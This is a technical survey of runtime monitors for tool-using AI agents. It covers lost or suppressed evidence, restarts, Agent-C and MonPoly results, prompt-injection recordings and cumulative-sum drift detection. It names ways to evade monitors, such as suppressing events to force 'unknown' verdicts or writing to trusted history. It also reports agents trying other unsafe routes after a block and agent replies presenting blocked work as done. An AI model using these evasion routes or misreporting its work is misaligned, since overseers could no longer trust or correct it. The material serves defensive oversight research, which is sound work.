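Kushwaha and colleagues tested 26 rules for Java programs on random traces of 5 to 10 events. The monitor missed some events but was given the number it missed. When each event had a 10% chance of starting a gap and gaps were about three events long, the monitor detected 60% to 95% of violations, depending on the rule. When the chance was 30% and gaps were about six events long, it detected 15% to 71%. The wide spread between rules is more informative than the percentages because real traces are not random.

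### What old records and known facts can settle

A monitor usually restarts from an older copy of its state, and some of those records are still reliable after a gap.

| Rule | What the old records still establish | What the gap leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Nothing definite about any file | Whether the user approved or revoked a deletion |
| R2 | A minimum for the total spent | Whether there were other payments |
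| R3 | Everyone on the list has opted out | Whether anyone else has |
| R4 | Which people had asked for erasure | Whether the agent has since erased their data, and whether others have asked |

Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct even when communication faults have altered the trace. A violation of R3 is trustworthy if the monitor has received Dana's opt-out and a later message to her, because no lost event could make that message acceptable. A violation of R1 isn't trustworthy if events were lost, because one of them may have been the approval. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, give an algorithm that tests whether a monitor can soundly check a given formula despite a temporary loss of events.

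For amounts of money, the monitor can keep a range instead of a set of states. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) calculates with such ranges for gaps with a known start and end. Suppose the monitor for R2 has records of $300 spent in the last 30 days but is missing two payments, both made with a card that refuses payments above $50. The true total is then between $300 and $400. The agent now tries to pay by bank transfer, which the card's limit doesn't affect. A transfer of $90 is allowed, because it brings the total to $490 at most. A transfer of $250 breaks the rule, because it brings the total to at least $550. The verdict on a transfer of $150 is "unknown", because the new total could be anywhere from $450 to $550.

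The card's limit is an example of an assumption, a fact about the system that rules out some possibilities. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues show in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* how to build assumptions into a monitor that tracks several possible states. A later event can then show what happened during a gap. Suppose the mail software automatically confirms every opt-out within a minute, and the monitor has lost some incoming mail but has a complete record of outgoing mail. If that record contains no confirmation to Dana, she didn't opt out during the gap. The verdict is only as reliable as the assumption, so the firm shouldn't assume anything that depends on the agent behaving well.

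The monitor can also look for the missing information elsewhere. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes "peek events", low-overhead observations of part of a program's current state that narrow down the possibilities at the end of a gap. In the office, the monitor could read the bank's list of recent payments after a restart, which would settle R2 at once.

Bartocci and Grosu also use a statistical model, learned from complete traces, to estimate the probability that a rule was broken during a gap. These estimates could help staff decide which "unknown" verdicts to check first. They are a poor reason to clear an action if someone may be suppressing evidence, because the missing events are then unlikely to be typical.

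### Why a deadline can force an "unknown" verdict

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that combines events from several sources. An adversary can delay or drop any message, or silence a source, but can't forge or alter events. The paper proves that under these conditions no monitor can be sound, decisive (never reporting "unknown") and available (giving a verdict by every deadline) at once.

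The theorem covers violations that consist of events from at least two sources and that no further event can undo. R3 fits if the software for incoming mail reports opt-outs and the messaging tool reports what the agent sends. The proof compares two executions:

| | Execution 1 | Execution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Opts out | Doesn't opt out |
| Incoming-mail software | Reports the opt-out, but the adversary drops the report | Has nothing to report |
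| Messaging tool | Reports a message to Dana | Reports a message to Dana |
| What the monitor receives | The message to Dana | The message to Dana |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

The monitor receives the same information in both executions, so by the deadline it must give the same verdict in both. Only the first contains a violation, so either "violation" or "no violation" would be wrong in one of them. Only "unknown" avoids an error, and a decisive monitor can't report that. The general proof takes a smallest set of events that amounts to a violation and removes one of them. The remaining events don't amount to a violation, but the monitor can't distinguish them from the full set with one event suppressed.

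The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The evidence comes from more than one source. A monitor located at a single source that has all the evidence doesn't need any messages.
- Messages can take arbitrarily long. If every message arrived within a minute, a minute of silence would show that there was nothing to report.
- The monitor has a deadline. Without one, it could wait for the missing evidence.

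The firm can often relax the deadline. For example, a payment reminder to Dana can wait until the missing mail arrives, but a monitor on a moving robot may not be able to wait.

The theorem as stated does not cover R1, because a deletion without an approval violates R1, and an approval that arrives late can reverse the verdict. But the same comparison works if the adversary drops the approval in one execution and the user never gives it in the other.

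An attacker can also exploit "unknown" verdicts. If the firm lets the agent proceed whenever the verdict is "unknown", anyone who can suppress evidence can get around the rule. If the firm blocks the agent's action instead, the same person can stop the office's work. Blocking is safer for deletions and payments, but the firm then needs a way to fill gaps in the evidence quickly.

Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues give another reason for having more than two verdicts. When several monitors observe the same system and any of them may crash, they can remain consistent only if each has enough verdicts to choose from.

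### Sequence numbers and periodic reports

To avoid always reporting "unknown", the monitor needs a way to establish that its evidence is complete. Kekatos and colleagues first have each source number its events consecutively. If the monitor receives events 41 and 43, event 42 must be lost or delayed. This check never raises a false alarm, but it can't detect the loss of a source's latest event until a later one arrives, and it can't distinguish an idle source from a silenced one.

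Periodic reports let the monitor detect both a missing latest event and a source that has stopped reporting. Once in every time window, each source sends its highest event number so far and the current time, even if it has been idle. If a report gives 44 as the highest number and the monitor has only received events up to 43, event 44 is missing. If no report arrives before a timeout, the monitor marks the source as unavailable. The timeout depends on assumptions about normal delays, because the monitor can't tell a slow report from a suppressed one. The monitor also has to use its own clock, because an adversary who silences a source also cuts off any time signal from it.

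A sound monitor needs at least one report from each source in each window, and one is enough however many events there are. If a source that could supply part of a violation sends nothing in a window, the monitor can't rule out a violation in that window.

A silenced source still looks normal until the timeout expires. Kekatos and colleagues therefore attach a time to each verdict, the latest moment up to which every source has accounted for its events. At 15:00, for example, the monitor might report "no violation up to 14:58". If a source goes silent, that time stops advancing, so the verdict becomes out of date but remains correct for the period it covers.

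In the experiments, a language model planned missions for a swarm of four surveillance robots. The experiments counted false all-clears, which are cases where a monitor reports no violation, based on supposedly complete evidence, even though one has occurred. The test included a run without faults, one with a dropped event and one with a jammed robot. The complete traces contained nine violations.

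| Design | False all-clears |
|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each robot | 9 |
| Central monitor that uses whatever arrives | 3 |
| Central monitor with sequence numbers and periodic reports | 0 |

The last design produced one false all-clear when an event was dropped and the monitor didn't check for gaps in the numbering, and two when a robot was jammed and the monitor had no clock of its own. With both safeguards, it produced no false all-clears. Nine violations are too few to estimate an error rate, and the proof already predicts this result when its assumptions hold, so the experiment mainly shows that the implementation works as designed.

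A further test varied what each robot sent. The monitor gave verdicts at regular intervals, and the table shows how many of them were false all-clears or "unknown":

| What each robot sent | Bytes per robot per window | False all-clears | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and reports | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Reports only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All events, no reports | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
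| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the reports reduced the data by less than 7% and caused 25 false all-clears. Leaving out the events caused no false all-clears, but the monitor could no longer detect any violations.

Kekatos and colleagues didn't test this design on agent sessions. In the office, the sources would be the software for mail, payments, files and approvals. The theory assumes that sources report their own activity honestly, so the agent's account of its actions can't be a source.

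The set of sources changes whenever a sub-agent starts or stops. Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor can't distinguish a source that has left from one that an adversary has silenced unless departures are reported in the same numbered, protected way as other events. In their test, a monitor that treated silence as departure gave 24 false all-clears, and one that treated it as suppression left 27 verdicts unresolved that the departure should have settled. Numbered records of arrivals and departures eliminated both problems. For the office, the software that runs the sub-agents could record each start and stop and include the sub-agent's last event number in the stop record. If a nightly restart killed a sub-agent before its last events reached the monitor, the monitor could tell from the missing stop record that the sub-agent's trace might be incomplete.

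### Restarting the monitor

Before a crash, the firm has to decide which component numbers the events and how long each source keeps its copies. Kekatos and colleagues tested what happens when an adversary destroys a coordinator, an intermediate computer that collects events from robots and forwards them to the monitor. If the coordinator numbered the events, its replacement restarted the numbering, so the loss could stay hidden for the rest of the mission. If the robots deleted their copies once the coordinator had acknowledged them, the missing events could not be recovered and none of the six runs reached a final verdict. All six runs reached one when the robots kept their copies until the monitor had acknowledged them.

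The office should therefore have each source number its own events and keep them until the monitor has saved them to disk. The monitor can then follow this procedure:

1. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint containing the monitor state and the number of the last event it includes from each source. Save both in one indivisible step, because otherwise a replay could count a payment twice or skip it.
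2. After a restart, load the latest intact checkpoint and treat everything after it as missing.
3. Ask each source to resend its later events, and ignore any event whose source and number the monitor has already processed.
4. Ask each source for its highest number and compare it with the events received.
5. While events are missing, track every possible state and report "unknown" where they disagree. Keep the events that arrive after a gap.
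6. When a gap closes, process the events again in order from the checkpoint and replace the "unknown" verdicts. Check R4's deadlines too, since one may have passed while the monitor was down.

In the following example, the monitor crashes 20 minutes after Dana opts out and has to restart from a checkpoint made before she did.

| Time | Event | Incoming mail the monitor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
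| Monday 16:00 | Monitor saves a checkpoint | Events 1–812 | |
| Monday 16:40 | Dana opts out (event 815) | Events 1–815 | No violation |
| Monday 17:00 | Monitor crashes | | |
| Tuesday 02:00 | Monitor loads the checkpoint; mail software gives 816 as its highest number | Events 1–812 | |
| Tuesday 02:01 | Mail software resends 813, 814 and 816 | All except 815 | |
| Tuesday 09:05 | Agent sends Dana a reminder | All except 815 | Unknown |
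| Tuesday 09:20 | Event 815 arrives | All | Violation at 09:05 |

If the firm had held the reminder until the gap closed, it would have waited 15 minutes and avoided the violation.

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) presents a monitor that accepts events in any order and represents gaps explicitly. It can safely restart empty, because its starting state means that nothing is known rather than that nothing has happened. It can then replay saved messages whenever it is idle, and filling a gap never reverses a definite verdict. On rules that involve data, it was up to about a thousand times slower than MonPoly, which needs events in order, but it still handled hundreds of events per second, which is enough for an office assistant.

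A source can also crash, and it may then have no reliable record of the last sequence number it used. Basin and colleagues suggest adding one to the number it recovers from disk. This may leave a permanent gap in the sequence, but it doesn't make any verdict wrong.

Replay can't recover events that nobody saved. *StateM* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's progress outside the model's context, and notes the same limit. After a restart or a compaction, the agent can look up its current stage and unresolved checks, but the system can't reconstruct work that was never stored.

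If a missing event is permanently lost, R2 still recovers by itself, as it does after a reset. For R3 and R4, staff would have to search the mailbox for opt-outs and erasure requests from the affected hours. If those emails are also lost, the firm can either stop writing to anyone whose status is in doubt or accept that it may write to someone who asked it to stop.

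## Checking order and timing rules on tool-using agents

A formula such as R1 refers to events like `delete(x)`, but an agent produces tool calls like `remove_document(id=4471)`. A program has to translate each call into an event before the monitor can check it, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct formula useless.

### From a tool call to an event

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) place the translator between the agent and the software that runs the tools, so the translator records what the agent actually requests, even if someone has manipulated the agent. Each event has a time, an actor, a kind (tool call, tool result, observation or user message), a tool, its arguments and labels describing the content.

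One tool call can make several facts true at once. If the assistant uses a tool that pays an invoice and emails the supplier a receipt, the monitor should receive `pay` and `message` with the same timestamp. A monitor that accepts only one fact per step would record them in two separate steps, so an approval from two calls ago might look five steps old. This causes no visible failure, but it makes every time window slightly wrong.

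The translator also needs the tool's result. A payment that the bank declines doesn't count towards R2, and a failed login isn't a login.

Tool names don't reliably show what a call does. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) classified tools by keywords in their names. Its first list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". The program therefore counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from reporting violations for the rest of its run. Correcting the list raised detection in the Slack tests from 40.3% to 63.9%, but the new list still classified only 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools correctly. An office assistant may have only a few dozen tools, so the firm can classify them by hand.

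### Blocking a call or flagging it afterwards

A monitor can judge a proposed call before it runs and block it, or let it run and flag the violation. The same formula works in both cases, because a blocking monitor evaluates it as if the call had already happened. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues make this check on a copy of the simulated world, so a blocked call doesn't affect the original. In their simulated missions, a planner that ignored the rules reached a forbidden state in most runs without blocking and in none with it. About four in five runs with a blocked call still reached an acceptable outcome.

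Blocking suits R1, R2 and R3, because deletions, payments and messages are hard to undo. Blocking can't enforce R4, because refusing actions will never make the agent erase Dana's data, so the monitor can only warn somebody before the deadline.

A firm can tolerate a much higher false positive rate from a rule that only flags actions than from one that blocks them. A mistaken flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken block stops legitimate work.

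An agent may respond to a block by trying another unsafe route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This result comes from one study, and other τ-bench experiments have found that blocking can increase the number of tasks completed properly.

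If the agent writes a plan first, a program can check the plan before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a finite-state machine and searches it for a path that breaks a rule. The agent receives that path and can repair the plan. In 20 test cases, the checker accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. It can catch an omission in advance, such as failing to close a security ticket that the plan opens. But Tuesday's plan to send reminders doesn't include Monday's opt-outs, so checking it against R3 would still require the monitor's list.

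### Agent-C: rules checked while the model writes the call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call as the language model generates it. Its rules use five predicates:

| Predicate, in simplified form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Before(A, B)` | Whenever the agent calls A, it has already called B |
| `After(A, B)` | Whenever the agent calls A, it calls B later |
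| `Seq(A, B)` | The agent calls A and later calls B |
| `Forall(A, condition)` | Every call to A meets the condition |
| `Exists(A, condition)` | At least one call to A meets the condition |

Conditions can compare arguments, refer to the results of earlier calls and read data that the tools hold. One rule for a shop requires the agent to successfully identify the customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

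If the agent's software records opt-outs as tool calls, R3 becomes:

`not Seq(optout(contact=a), True, message(contact=b), a == b)`

The other office rules fit less well. `Before(delete, approve)` would accept an approval the user has since revoked, so the rule would have to look up whether the approval is still in force. The predicates cover the order of calls but not clock time, and they don't add up amounts. For R2, another program would have to calculate the 30-day total and make it available to Agent-C.

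Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, with a number for each position in the trace. `Before(delete, approve)` for the same item becomes:

`for every t: if call t is delete(x), then for some t' < t, call t' is approve(x)`

For `After`, the condition is t' > t. Agent-C also adds the requirement that the trace ends at some point and stays ended.

To check a proposed call, Agent-C combines the trace so far, the new call and the rules into one formula. It passes the formula to Z3, a solver that searches for a way to make a set of logical and arithmetical conditions true together. A solution means that at least one continuation satisfies every rule. If none exists, the call has already made a violation unavoidable. The full procedure is:

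1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. Agent-C reads any tool data that the rules mention.
3. The solver looks for a continuation that satisfies the rules.
4. If it finds one, the tool runs and Agent-C adds the call and its result to the trace.
5. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. At the limit, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's prompt.

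A call goes ahead only if the solver confirms it, so a solver that runs out of time blocks the call.

Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call when it runs on an open-weight model, because the model's internal probabilities are available, but it has to request the whole call again when the model is behind a company's API. On the retail tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% properly when Agent-C discarded only the faulty part and 36.5% when it requested the whole call again. Discarding only the faulty part also used fewer tokens.

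Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. They compared it with AgentSpec, another rule system, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy. In the table, conformance is the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the rules. Utility is the percentage in which it followed the rules and completed the task.

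| Agent and safeguard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
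| GPT-5, none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests.

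### What 100% conformance covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C permits leaves the trace compliant, so the 100% figure is mainly evidence that the software works as designed. It doesn't measure whether the agent was useful. Qwen3-32B with Agent-C failed to complete almost half of the retail tasks, and an agent that refused every request would also comply with a rule to identify customers first.

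The proof applies to the formal rules, which may not match the written policy. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into rules, Qwen3-8B got the same score as it had with handwritten rules. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent.

Some rules depend on the customer's approval, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which adds an approval to the trace. These rules can therefore check whether the agent recorded an approval, but not whether the customer gave one.

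Agent-C's rules also apply only to tool calls, so an agent that obtained private data legitimately could still reveal it in an ordinary reply. The method also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. In the office, that assumption would fail if a user revoked an approval between the check and the deletion.

Rules about later actions depend on where a run ends. If the agent tries to finish while an `After` duty is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status, and the proof doesn't cover runs that end this way. Suppose the office wrote "after an erasure request, erase the data" as an `After` rule. Instead of R4's 30 days, the agent would have to erase the data the same day if every nightly restart counted as an end, or could postpone the erasure forever without breaking the rule if the run never ended.

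Agent-C also keeps the whole trace, unlike a past-time monitor that stores one bit per operator. The solver reuses earlier work, but the formula still grows with every call. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, the average run took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without a safeguard. Each run was a single customer conversation, so these times give little indication of the overhead after months of office work.

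### What other systems remember

*AgentSpec* (2025) defines rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. The office could write a rule that runs when the agent starts a payment, checks whether the amount exceeds $100 and, if so, asks the user to confirm. This rule needs only the current call. Some AgentSpec rules also take earlier actions into account, but Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues point out that typical rules in systems of this kind use at most a flag set earlier in the session. AgentSpec would need extra code to keep the 30-day list for R2.

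TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues, checks conversations against rules written in past-time temporal logic. Nikolaou and colleagues describe these rules as covering the conversation up to the moment of the check. A rule can therefore depend on the conversation's first message, but not on an opt-out made in another conversation.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) study a record of work rather than a list of prohibitions. A user gives an agent a project with several steps, then asks for them out of order, cancels one and sometimes asks for a repeat. A program outside the prompt records whether each step is to do, blocked, done or cancelled. It marks a step as done only when it receives a receipt showing that the step was carried out, so the agent's claim to have finished is not enough.

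The experiment varied how this record reached the agent. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no mistake in 44 turns. The table gives results for 10-step projects, with 128 projects per cell. The agent did no extended reasoning before each reply.

| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 32% |
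| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 68% |
| The instruction, with wrong actions blocked | 98% | 98% |

Even when given an accurate checklist, agents repeated finished steps, so a firm that shows the assistant its list of opt-outs should still check each message. Extended reasoning narrowed the differences. Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning scored 80% when given only the conversation and 95% with blocking.

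Blocking depended on an accurate record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of about 0.8 errors per project into the record, success fell from 98% to 72%. Blocking also depended on the program matching each request to the right step. Rewording the requests lowered the program's matching accuracy from 100% to about 98%, and success with blocking fell from 100% to 78%, because a single wrong match can spoil a whole project.

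Another benchmark required the agent to recognise from free text when an action was due. Letting the program block based on its own judgement reduced Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%. R3's monitor faces the same risk if it has to decide whether "please give it a rest for a while" is an opt-out.

The agent also needs to be told that its action was blocked. In one set of tests, when the refusal notice came a turn late, 70 of 86 replies about blocked actions read as if the work had been done. When the notice came in the same turn, none of 89 replies did.

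Amazon's commercial service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, supports history-based rules. On Amazon's AI blog, Eichenberger describes rules that use the agent's session history to enforce the order of steps, limit spending or require human approval. A token links the calls that belong together. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that any outside component in the chain must pass this token on, and that the AgentCore components must share an account and a region. A firm using these rules for R2 would need to find out whether the spending total carries over into a new session.

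| System | What it remembers | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Every tool call, its result and selected tool data | One run |
| AgentSpec | The current call and, for some rules, earlier actions | At most the session in typical rules |
| TemporalGuard | What its rules need from the conversation | One conversation |
| Zhang and colleagues' program | Steps, their order, their status and receipts | One project in one conversation |
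| Amazon's temporal policies | The agent's session history | One session |

### Replaying recorded attacks through MonPoly

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested temporal rules on existing recordings of agents and did not run any agents themselves. The recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which each tool call looks harmless until the last one does damage. They converted the recorded calls into events and passed the STAC events to MonPoly, the monitor that keeps tables of data and their ages.

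They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or its settings.

| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

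Two other monitors, DejaVu and a formally verified version of MonPoly, also flagged 347 STAC chains, so a fault in MonPoly probably doesn't explain the results.

The real weakness was in the recordings, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs and only six STAC chains contained an explicit approval. The condition "once approved" was therefore almost always false, and the rules flagged nearly every action of a risky type, as a list of forbidden keywords would have done. A monitor for R1 that has just lost its list of approvals makes the same kind of error.

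The problem is clearest in the banking tests, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is part of the agent's normal job. In the travel tests, where risky actions were rarer, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything the agent proposes, and adding an approval field wouldn't change that. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before making changes, 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%) contained the user's permission before a change. A benchmark can therefore record approvals, but only if it gives the user a turn in which to grant them.

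The timing of the alarms favours blocking calls over flagging them for human review. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, and in the rest no rule raised an alarm. The early alarms typically came only one call before the harmful one, which may leave a reviewer a few seconds to respond.

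Some harm has little to do with the order of actions. In R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, most unsafe records involve the content of the text, such as a privacy leak or bad advice. The five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

### Rules tied to data and time

More specific rules did better. One flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. Another flagged an email only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the user's contacts.

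| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These figures rest on only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the payee rule removed false alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed them from 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs. The new rules could not add false alarms, because each flags a subset of what the old one flagged. But the payee rule still stops about a quarter of legitimate banking work, which makes it unsuitable for blocking.

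History that an outsider can write to isn't reliable evidence. The fix is to treat a payee as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup the agent made. This stopped the manipulation the researchers tested without changing how many attacks or harmless runs the rule flagged. It doesn't protect against a compromised lookup tool.

The researchers propose further safeguards, such as requiring a trusted contact to predate the session and an approval to name the exact payee and amount, but the recordings lack the information needed to test them.

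The recordings have no timestamps either, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules about time:

| Rule | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting data needs consent from the last 24 hours | Consent 12 hours ago | Consent 48 hours ago |
| At most two commands to a device in 6 hours | Commands more than 6 hours apart | Third command within 6 hours |
| Running a task needs authorisation from the last 8 hours | Authorisation 6 hours ago | Authorisation 40 hours ago |

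MonPoly gave the right verdict in every case and on all 1,400 generated traces. Because the researchers designed those traces around the rules, the perfect score shows that MonPoly handles time correctly, but not how often such rules would catch a real attack.

### A twelve-field trace format

To make better tests possible, the researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event. The office could use them as follows:

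| Fields | Use in the office |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | R2's 30-day window and R4's deadline |
| `actor`, `session_id` | Who acted, and in which session |
| `tool`, `action` | The tool's name and the type of event |
| `object`, `recipient` | The item under R1 and the contact under R3 |
| `approval_id` | The approval that a deletion relies on |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where information came from and whether to trust it |
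| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether the action had its intended effect |

The three attack collections record tools, actions, and some objects and recipients. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, states, and trust domains. The software that runs the tools has all this information when a tool is called, so recording it would take little extra work.

The office would need at least two more fields. R2 requires the amount of each payment, which has no field of its own. The format also lacks a sequence number from each source, so the monitor may not notice a missing event.

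### Tests beyond one session

The published experiments with Agent-C, the task-state program and the MonPoly replay all stop at the end of a session. Agent-C starts each run with an empty trace. Zhang and colleagues list multi-session state, budgets and expiry dates as out of scope, which excludes most of what R2 and R4 need. The MonPoly replay checked each recording separately. Dantas and colleagues likewise conclude that runtime monitoring of agents gives guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of work.

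If the office used the `Seq` version of R3 and restarted Agent-C every night, Dana's opt-out on Monday would be missing from Tuesday's trace. The solver would permit the reminder, and both days would count as 100% compliant.

Agent-C could avoid this by reading opt-outs from the contact database, which survives the restart, instead of from its own trace. This would work only if the assistant couldn't change those entries. Kamath and colleagues already use tool data this way to check who owns an order, but they didn't test whether such a rule still works after a restart.

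## Adding up weak evidence over a run that never ends

Some concerns don't fit an exact rule. Suppose the office assistant starts giving suppliers slightly more information about customers than the suppliers need. No single email breaks R1 to R4, and a reviewer who read only one would probably let it pass. A program can give each session a suspicion score, from 0 for ordinary to 1 for clearly wrong, and the monitor can add up the evidence across sessions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring deployed language models this way, with the statistical methods that factories use to detect a process going out of adjustment.

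### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM, in 1954. The monitor keeps one number, S, which starts at zero. After a session with score x, it makes this update:

`S becomes max(0, S + x − k)`

The monitor keeps a running total, S. Scores above the allowance k raise S, and scores below k lower it, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h.

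Suppose the assistant's sessions normally score 0.1 on average, and the firm sets k to 0.2 and h to 5. Normal sessions pull S down by 0.1 on average, so it stays near zero. If the assistant's behavior changes and the average rises to 0.4, S gains about 0.2 per session and reaches 5 after about 25 sessions. With one session a day, the alarm comes in the fourth week after the change.

A monitor cleared after every session never detects this change. No score exceeds 1, so a single session can add at most 0.8 to S, which can't reach 5. Clearing it weekly hardly helps, since seven sessions at the new average add only 1.4.

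*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on these tests, recommends setting k halfway between the normal average and the average the firm wants to detect quickly, so k should be 0.2 to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The chapter also shows how to estimate the new average when the alarm goes off, by dividing S by the number of sessions since it was last zero and adding k. In the example, that gives 5/25 + 0.2 = 0.4.

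A poor choice of k can make the test nearly useless. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied counters that decide when an agent should stop trusting a stored answer. Many such counters give a success and a failure equal weight, which sets k to 0.5. If an answer that used to fail 5% of the time starts failing 25% of the time, successes still outnumber failures and the sum keeps returning to zero. Counting each failure as +7 and each success as −1 sets k to 0.125. The sum then falls by an average of 0.6 per use at the old failure rate and rises by an average of 1 per use at the new one.

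In a run that never ends, k also has to be above the normal average. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies the test to the turns of a conversation, subtracts the average score for harmless conversations. This can work for a short conversation, but over a long run S would have no tendency to fall and would eventually climb by chance. If session scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, S would reach 5 after about 280 normal sessions.

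The test can only add up evidence that is already in the individual scores. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) found that if harmful and harmless actions get the same scores, no choice of k or h will separate them.

### Two ways for the sum to reach zero

The cumulative sum test often returns to zero by itself, which may seem to justify clearing it on a schedule. The following seven sessions show the difference, again with k at 0.2:

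| Session | Score | S, kept | S, cleared before each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The kept sum returns to zero at session 4 because two low scores cancel out the high one. From session 5 the scores are consistently high, so the sum builds up, while the other monitor starts again each session.

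The description of the test in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows why the test can safely reset itself to zero. Nobody knows when a change might have begun, so the test in effect tries every possible starting point and keeps the one with the strongest evidence. When S is zero, no starting point gives a positive total, so the monitor can drop the earlier scores without weakening the evidence for a later change. A nightly restart, by contrast, clears the sum whatever the scores were, and loses the most evidence when the sum is just below h.

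There is one other good time to clear the sum, which is after an alarm, when staff have investigated and fixed the cause.

### Windows, decay and lifetime totals

Averaging the scores ignores persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a weighted average of equal scores is the same as any one of them. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5 and the alarm level is 0.7, the average never triggers an alarm, however long the conversation lasts. Corll instead starts from the highest score and adds to it for persistence and for variety of suspicious patterns. This method detected 90.8% of 588 attack conversations that Corll had assembled from known attack phrases, and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones.

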